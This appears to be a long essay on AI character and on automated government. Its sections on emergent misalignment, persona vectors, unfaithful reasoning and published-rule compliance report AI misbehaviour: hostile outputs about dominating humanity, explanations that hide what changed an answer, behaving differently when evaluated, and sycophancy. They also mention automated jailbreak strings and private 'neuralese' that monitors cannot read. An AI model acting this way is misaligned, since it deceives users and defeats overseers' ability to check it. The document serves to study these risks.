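Anthropic relies on a model's character and judgment in most situations, because rules can't anticipate everything and training on a narrow rule can affect more than the behaviour the rule covers. A model taught to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. But Anthropic grants that clear rules are more transparent and predictable than judgment, and that violations are easier to spot, and it keeps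 a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very serious.

A developer could instead train a model to seem less like a person, for example by having it deny having emotions. Marks and colleagues warn that this might backfire. If the network represents the Assistant as a character who would have emotions, it may learn from the denials that the Assistant is hiding them. Similarly, they argue that when a model must keep its instructions confidential, training it to say "I can't tell you" should be safer than training it to claim that it doesn't know, because the false claim is evidence of a character who lies.

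These arguments come from Anthropic, which sells access to the character in question and acknowledges that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it encourages. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object to framing an AI system as something close to a person. They want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, which would at least give outsiders a standard that the company didn't write.

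A model could weigh harms roughly as a decent person would and still report its decisions on a plain form, so a human-like character doesn't require a human-like interface.

### When one bad habit changes the whole character

Some of the best evidence that an AI's character matters comes from experiments that damaged it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to coding. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some were about dominating humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

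None of the training examples mentioned dominating humanity. Marks and colleagues explain the result by the sort of character who might slip flaws into a customer's code, such as a malicious person, who would do other bad things too. Other researchers have produced similar changes with wrong answers to medical questions. The pattern extends beyond malice. After training on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

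One way to make this precise is to treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Let h be a hypothesis about its character, x the user's request and y the reply. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

The invented figures below show how quickly such evidence can add up. Before the bad examples, the network gives a 99% chance to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. A helpful character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

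(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

A second example raises it to about 96%.

If the user *asks* for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, both characters would probably comply, so the reply gives almost no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Consistent with this, when researchers changed the requests in the training data to ask for insecure code, the resulting model did not become broadly hostile. Developers now use this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, to limit the damage from bad examples. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

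They consider the strict version of the formula somewhat too strong, since post-training also teaches networks some new things. The persona account also explains several of these results after the fact, which is easier than predicting them. Better support comes from studies that change how AI characters are described in a model's training text and then observe how the model behaves. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pre-training text made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

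Traits that go together in people also tend to go together in the model. This is somewhat encouraging for people living under an AI, because seeing it cheat in one area would give them reason to distrust it in others. But the comparison with people has limits, since a programmer who gets into sloppy habits at work does not usually start wanting to rule the world. A few thousand examples on one subject changed the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Most of its answers stayed normal, so Ana might deal with such a model for days before she saw the change.

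An AI that ran many public services would presumably need frequent retraining. If a single update can change its character, years of experience with that character are a poor guide to its conduct. An update meant to speed up parking appeals might alter how it treats prisoners, and nobody would think to check for that. A milder change occurred in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published guidelines. OpenAI attributed the change to giving some kinds of feedback the wrong weight in training.

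### Finding traits inside the network

Researchers can also look for a model's character in its internal activity. At each step, part of the network's state is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, researchers record the average state when the model is flattering someone and when it isn't, and subtract:

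v = average state with the trait − average state without it

They can then measure how far any new state lies along v. They can also push the state along v while the model is writing and see whether the text becomes more flattering. This second step matters because a direction might accompany a trait without helping to produce it.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such patterns for several traits, including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, and reports that they control the model's character. Training data, instructions and examples within a conversation could all change how strongly these patterns were active. The company still calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science".

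Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly hostile after narrow training. As Marks and colleagues recount, Wang's group found that one internal feature had the strongest control over the hostility, and they could raise or lower the model's bad behaviour by adjusting it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The narrow training therefore seems to have drawn on a representation of such characters that the model had already learned.

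Lu and colleagues found a direction along which a model is more or less like its usual Assistant. Helpful, professional human characters were near the Assistant's end. The direction already existed before post-training, which supports the idea that developers select a persona more than they create one. Some conversations, especially emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant's usual position and made them behave less like it. This would be a problem for an AI authority, because people often deal with authorities when they are frightened or grieving.

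These methods might one day let a city monitor an AI for traits it fears, such as dishonesty, and stop a new version if the readings changed after an update. Overseers have no similar way to measure a human official's dishonesty while he speaks.

Such readings are limited because researchers find the directions they look for. Marks and colleagues also admit that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model develops later, which would make models look more human-like than they are. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but even a small share could matter if it affected important decisions.

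People can also know an AI's traits without knowing why it made a particular decision. A monitor might correctly show that an AI was honest and calm when it refused Ana's licence, but she still wouldn't know that it had used the tide tables for the wrong inlet. To make the AI's reasoning legible to her, researchers would have to trace how it reached that refusal.

### Explanations the model did not follow

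Researchers have traced how models compute their answers in a few simple cases, and one case shows that a model's explanation of its method can differ from the method it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, and another computed that its last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

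The answer was right and the explanation described a valid method, but the network had used a different one. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add in whatever way worked. A human-like persona may make such mistakes more likely, because human text contains plausible explanations for almost any act. People also misreport how they reach decisions, so an AI could resemble a person in this respect and still mislead everyone about its reasons.

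Some AI self-descriptions are plainly false. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when writing about sugar cravings. Marks and colleagues also mention that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody is likely to believe the delivery claim, but if an AI gave a false but ordinary reason for refusing a permit, the falsehood would be much harder to notice.

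Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reveal more than an explanation given afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

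If figures like these held in Ana's case, a refusal letter that didn't mention her being a newcomer would be weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose that being a newcomer influences 100 of every 1,000 refusals, and that the AI admits this in 25 of those 100. Then 975 letters don't mention it, but it still influenced 75 of those refusals. Ana should put the chance of bias at 10% before opening her letter, and at about 7.7% after finding no mention of it.

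The experiment used planted hints, and the models could often answer its questions without much written reasoning. On harder problems, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve them, and its text would then reveal more about how it reached the answer. Both models are also old now. But the result still shows that readable reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

A model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning, the model checked the sum and concluded that it was correct. It then told the user that the sum was incorrect, apologised and said that it was correct after all. The researchers suspect that the model has a strong habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks.

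They also describe how a system could mislead people without any of its characters lying. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might do so by simulating Alice for most questions and switching to Bob when asked about those Games. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so an examiner who tested each character for honesty would find nothing wrong, although the system as a whole was concealing information it had.

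Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's account of itself as settled evidence. It says in Claude's constitution that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. Overseers also can't count on written reasoning staying readable. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that models will develop "neuralese", a private language that suits the task but that human monitors can't understand. They expect reasoning to stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, but they don't know whether networks do.

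Overseers can partly avoid the problem by testing decisions directly, as the hint experiment did. They could submit Ana's application again with only her length of residence changed. If the AI now approved it, they would know that residence mattered, regardless of the reason given in her letter. The test works only if someone suspects the right factor and the AI can't tell the test application from a real one.

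### Do published rules predict what a model will do?

Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. These resemble the legible rules that Yudkowsky hoped an AI would give people, except that they bind the AI instead of its users. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow them.

The researchers took individual statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each one, a language model invented situations where the statement would apply, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote test questions. The researchers kept 20 questions per statement, 2,360 in all, and put them to 16 models from six developers. A language model then judged whether each reply complied. For the main result, the researchers had each developer's model judge its own replies, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy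 the company's rules in its own judgement.

| Developer | Statements tested | Questions | Replies judged to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Scores averaged over three judges from different companies were similar, so lenient self-marking doesn't seem to explain them. The comparison between companies is less informative. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, and the Gemini models that Ahmed and colleagues tested may never have been meant to follow them. Anthropic's rules came from its 2023 constitution, a list of separate principles that it has since replaced. Newer models tested against newer rules might do better or worse.

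The percentages also don't show how often models break their rules in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose questions that ranged from easy to hard to comply with, rather than a typical sample of what users ask.

Some of the failures were the judges' fault. One of OpenAI's rules requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant for being too specific, though most people would want the instructions. The models arguably followed the rule's purpose, while the judges applied its wording, so even a careful reader of the published rule could not have predicted which reply would pass.

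The score also doesn't show how predictable an AI's failures are, which matters to people who must plan around it. An AI that keeps its rules 80% of the time might break every rule one time in five, apparently at random, or it might always keep four rules out of five and always break the fifth. People could learn to live with the second AI because even its failures would be predictable. The results varied a good deal from rule to rule. For instance, OpenAI's rules call for very short refusals without moralising. Its GPT models mostly managed this, while Anthropic's models tended to write long refusals, even though they complied more with OpenAI's rules overall. So at least some of the failures followed a pattern that people could learn, but only from experience, because the published rules don't contain it.

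### Where the character stops

None of these tests shows that the persona accounts for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a *shoggoth* that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The shoggoth, another of Lovecraft's monsters, is almost exactly the reader's "buddy cthulu". The people who build the models say they are uncertain which view is closest to the truth.

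One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which the network does nothing but predict text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message saying that a coin flip would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same network before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

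A pure text predictor would have no reason to favour heads, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or only that one character's traits affect everything it writes. In either case, a model with a strong preference might bias a forecast that people take to be neutral. Such a bias would be worrying in an AI that both forecasts floods and decides who must move.

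At other times the model stops acting in character. Some models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually produced text resembling their pre-training data. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the network rather than reveal a hidden wish of the Assistant. That distinction matters for theory, but a resident would be in just as much danger if a neighbour found such a string.

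### From present models to a far more capable one

The persona account depends on how developers train models now, and that may change. Networks learn human characters from pre-training on human text, and post-training has so far rewarded behaviour that such a character could plausibly show. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any persona. Networks that learned chess and Go only by playing, with no human games to imitate, became superhuman without a human character to draw on. Training an AI to run hundreds of factories directly, or to work from industrial sensors, might likewise reward behaviour unlike that of any human character.

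An authority over human affairs would probably need this kind of training. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They think it could remain as useful or become much less so. Its holding up for one year is mildly reassuring about the next, but it is weak evidence about a system that surpasses people at everything.

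Greater capability might also change an AI's character. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter considered what would happen if Claude spent the equivalent of millennia thinking about good and bad while transforming itself, and doubted that it would reach the conclusions humans would. Humans who did the same would at least start from human preferences. Claude's present good manners are compatible with either outcome, since two systems can agree on every question they have been asked and disagree on later ones. Extrapolated volition faces the same difficulty if the system doing the extrapolating only superficially resembles the people whose volition it extrapolates.

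Testing more cases gives only limited assurance about an AI that makes many decisions. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. A perfect score on 2,360 questions would put the rate below about 0.13%, which allows up to about 12,700 failures a year at ten million decisions a year. Even this bound applies only to decisions like those in the test, and a new kind of authority would face decisions that no test had sampled.

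It also assumes that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Hua and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, trained a model on documents stating that it added a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then did so when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it. The notes were harmless, and because the researchers had planted the habit themselves, they could check whether they had found it. Examiners of a far more capable AI would not know what to look for, and the AI might recognise a test despite their efforts to disguise it.

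## Automated government and public opinion about it

Many governments already let software make or prepare decisions about taxes, debts and benefits. Most of this software is far simpler than a language model. Human officials control each system, and it covers only a small part of people's lives. But the people affected usually can't opt out, unlike volunteers in an experiment.

### Tax returns that arrive already completed

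The Norwegian tax authority collects figures that employers and banks have to report, works out each person's tax and sends them a completed return. Since 2008, the authority has treated silence as acceptance, so most wage earners who agree with the return don't need to reply. Someone who spots a mistake can correct it, and can appeal if the authority disagrees. Denmark and Sweden have similar systems.

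Norwegian taxpayers don't need to understand the software behind their tax returns, because they know roughly what they earned and can compare the return with their payslips. An ordinary mistake takes a few minutes to correct. Silence is imperfect evidence of approval, since some people never open the return and so miss a deduction the authority didn't know about. Still, the system makes binding decisions about money for millions of people and has become a routine part of life in Norway.

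### Robodebt

Australia also used tax records to make automatic decisions, with much worse results. Its scheme, popularly called "Robodebt", sought to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

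The tax office knew what people had earned in a year, but their benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. The scheme often filled the gap by dividing the year's income by 26. Take a student called Mia, who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. In this invented example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full $500. But averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year and credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight. Her benefit should then have been

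$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and would demand $5,850 that she didn't owe.

An expert witness to the commission, writing on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, pointed out that averaging effectively assumes stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

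The calculation was a division by 26, which anyone can follow, but the department's letters did not make clear how it had arrived at the debt. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips that might be years old. In the terms used earlier, the scheme was opaque but not incomprehensible.

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that the law probably didn't permit debts based on averaged income. Recipients later challenged their debts, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department could accept each one, cancel that person's debt and keep averaging other recipients' income.

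The robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts when it was about to lose a Federal Court test case. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly $4,000 per person.

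The Royal Commission started work in 2022. It heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese repeated in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also strongly criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme ran for more than four years even though Australia had courts, a tribunal and independent watchdogs throughout.

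### Two Dutch systems for finding fraud

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", combined government records about Dutch residents to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating, which officials then followed up, but it did not impose penalties itself. The government would not disclose the risk model, and nobody had to tell residents that the system had processed their data.

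Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, took the Dutch state to court over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life, according to The Hague District Court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It did not first establish how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged, which outsiders could hardly have found out. The court ordered the government to stop using the system, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020).

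According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the judges accepted that detecting fraud, SyRI's purpose, was a "pressing social need", but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy. In a translation by the blogger Bouter (2020), they called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Bouter thought the victory was a sham in practice. It was certainly limited, because the state could try again with a better-drafted law.

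A second Dutch system did far more damage. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over the childcare benefit they received. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should check, and the model gave a claim a higher risk score if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. Officials then often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small error, such as a missing signature, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

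The parents could not find out why the authority had selected them, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. They could go to court, but for years the country's highest administrative court accepted that a small error justified reclaiming everything. It changed its position only in October 2019. By then a lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament had uncovered much of the story. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and was still processing claims years later.

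The model only advised officials on whom to check, and people made the ruinous decisions. But a family the model never flagged might have made the same small mistake as a flagged family and kept its money. People can miss this power to influence who gets checked when they debate "AI that decides".

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella. The Tirana Times (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". This is perhaps the closest any government has come to claiming to have appointed a benevolent machine.

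Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. In a speech to parliament that month, the avatar argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The face and voice are those of Anila Bisha, an actor who says she never consented to their use for the virtual minister. She has sued the government (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

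The German broadcaster DW found that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member, but made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear and the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating the agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister. They had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, although nobody had been indicted, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. But even if software can't take bribes, it offers little protection against corruption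 when the people who write its instructions can be bribed.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasoning in November. It refused partly because it considered Diella a platform for processing procurement data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Responsibility always stays with the official who legally holds the power, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

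Two judges dissented. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the merits because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. Their worry is reasonable, because a company that loses a contract might complain to a character who has no powers instead of asking which official made the decision.

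The majority's principle makes it harder for a politician to blame the machine, which was Chesterman's concern about giving AI public office. It doesn't by itself help a losing bidder find out what the software did. That question is becoming more practical, since Rama has presented a new procurement system that will use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. The government also claims over three million interactions with Diella as an assistant on the state's online services portal, as reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often Diella's answers were right.

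### Would better intentions have helped?

Some of this harm came from officials' goals and some from secrecy. To separate the two, the table describes what would have happened if a well-meaning operator had run each system with the same method and secrecy. The entries are judgments, since nobody can rerun the cases.

| System | What good intentions would probably have changed | What could still have gone wrong |
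|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The operator would have stopped once tribunals rejected averaging | False debts from the start, which many people would have paid |
| SyRI | Little, since the court already accepted the purpose | Nobody outside could check whom the model flagged, or why |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Small errors would have led to small repayments | A skewed choice of whom to investigate |
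| Diella | Officials would not have overstated its role | Bidders unable to tell how software affected their bids |

Good intentions would have mattered a great deal in the childcare case, where the cruelty lay mainly in the size of the repayments. But they would not have changed Robodebt's arithmetic, so a department that wished Mia well would still have sent her the same demand for $5,850.

The well-meaning department would have behaved differently afterwards, but only if it had learned of the mistake and recognised what kind of mistake it was. Suppose it sends out 400,000 false demands and 1% of recipients appeal and win. If the department corrects only those 4,000 debts, 396,000 remain, but if it looks for what the cases have in common, it can cancel all 400,000. A benevolent AI would presumably look for the common error, but it would have fewer appeals to learn from if recipients couldn't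 see how it had calculated their debts, because many would pay without appealing.

These cases therefore suggest that it matters more whether people can understand the decisions than whether they can understand the machinery behind them. The Norwegian taxpayer is well protected despite knowing nothing about the tax authority's databases. Mia could have understood Robodebt's method in a minute if someone had told her what it was.

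The comparison has a limit. A human could establish Mia's true entitlement from her payslips, and judges could eventually work out that averaging was unlawful. But payslips could not show that a superintelligence was wrong to refuse someone a benefit because of its forecast of the next thirty years.

### What the law gives the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

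In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

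The word "actually" is a problem for language models, because their explanations can leave out what changed the answer. An official who asks a model why it rejected a claim and passes on its reply in good faith may give the claimant a false explanation. Rerunning the claim through the model with one fact changed would be more reliable and fits what the court suggested.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions made using AI, including some in which a human takes part. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include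 those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and some used in education, employment, policing and migration.

The right has large gaps. A licence to run a ferry isn't on the list, so Ana probably couldn't use the right. Mia perhaps couldn't either, even if she lived in the EU, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of their own case, which would not have shown Ana that the AI was licensing residents' boats with the same defect as hers. An explanation also doesn't reverse the decision, so people still depend on ordinary appeals for that.

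It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. Until a court decides, December 2027 is the safer date to plan by.

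### Would people accept an AI in place of officials?

The most quoted survey on this subject comes from IE University in Spain. In January 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were opposed.

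In the university's 2019 survey, only about a quarter of Europeans, in eight countries, favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The later result doesn't show that support doubled in two years, because the countries and the questions were both different. The 2021 question was about giving AI some seats in a chamber where humans might still outvote it, a proposal that also meant fewer politicians.

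Someone who despises parliament could welcome that second part while caring little about AI. Researchers could separate the two attitudes by randomly assigning each respondent one of three proposals, which would give the seats to an AI, to citizens chosen by lot, or to nobody. If all three were equally popular, the answers would mostly reflect distrust of politicians.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people each assessed one of three arrangements, in which EU politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or they decided together. Participants saw politicians deciding alone as the most open to citizens. They rated politicians working with AI no differently from politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard the AI deciding alone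 as illegitimate on all three measures.

The participants were judging a description, and the word "together" may have reassured them more than it should have, since officials also worked together with a model in the childcare scandal.

People also accept AI more readily in some jobs than in others. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 70% of American adults thought AI should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims, but far fewer wanted it to help decide how to govern the country. SyRI and the childcare model both went wrong in detecting fraud, but most respondents probably imagined the system investigating other people.

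*Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a British experiment closer to Ana's situation. People compared AI systems with randomly varied features for processing visa and parking permit applications. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but for parking permits, people preferred limited human input to giving officials wide discretion. Accuracy, transparency and a way to appeal also increased acceptance. Human involvement did little to make up for other faults, such as inaccuracy. People in this study seem to have wanted much of what the Norwegian taxpayer has.

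Explanations also affect trust, at least in some settings. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the two cases. Participants could not check whether an explanation was true, so a false one might have affected trust just as much.

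Even an overwhelming majority in such a survey would not authorise an AI to govern. Respondents give an opinion in a few seconds about a system they have never lived under, and their answer binds nobody. They can't attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. A referendum could at least include conditions, and the people who voted yes would be consenting to the result. Whether it could bind everyone else, or the next generation, would depend on whether they could still vote the AI out.
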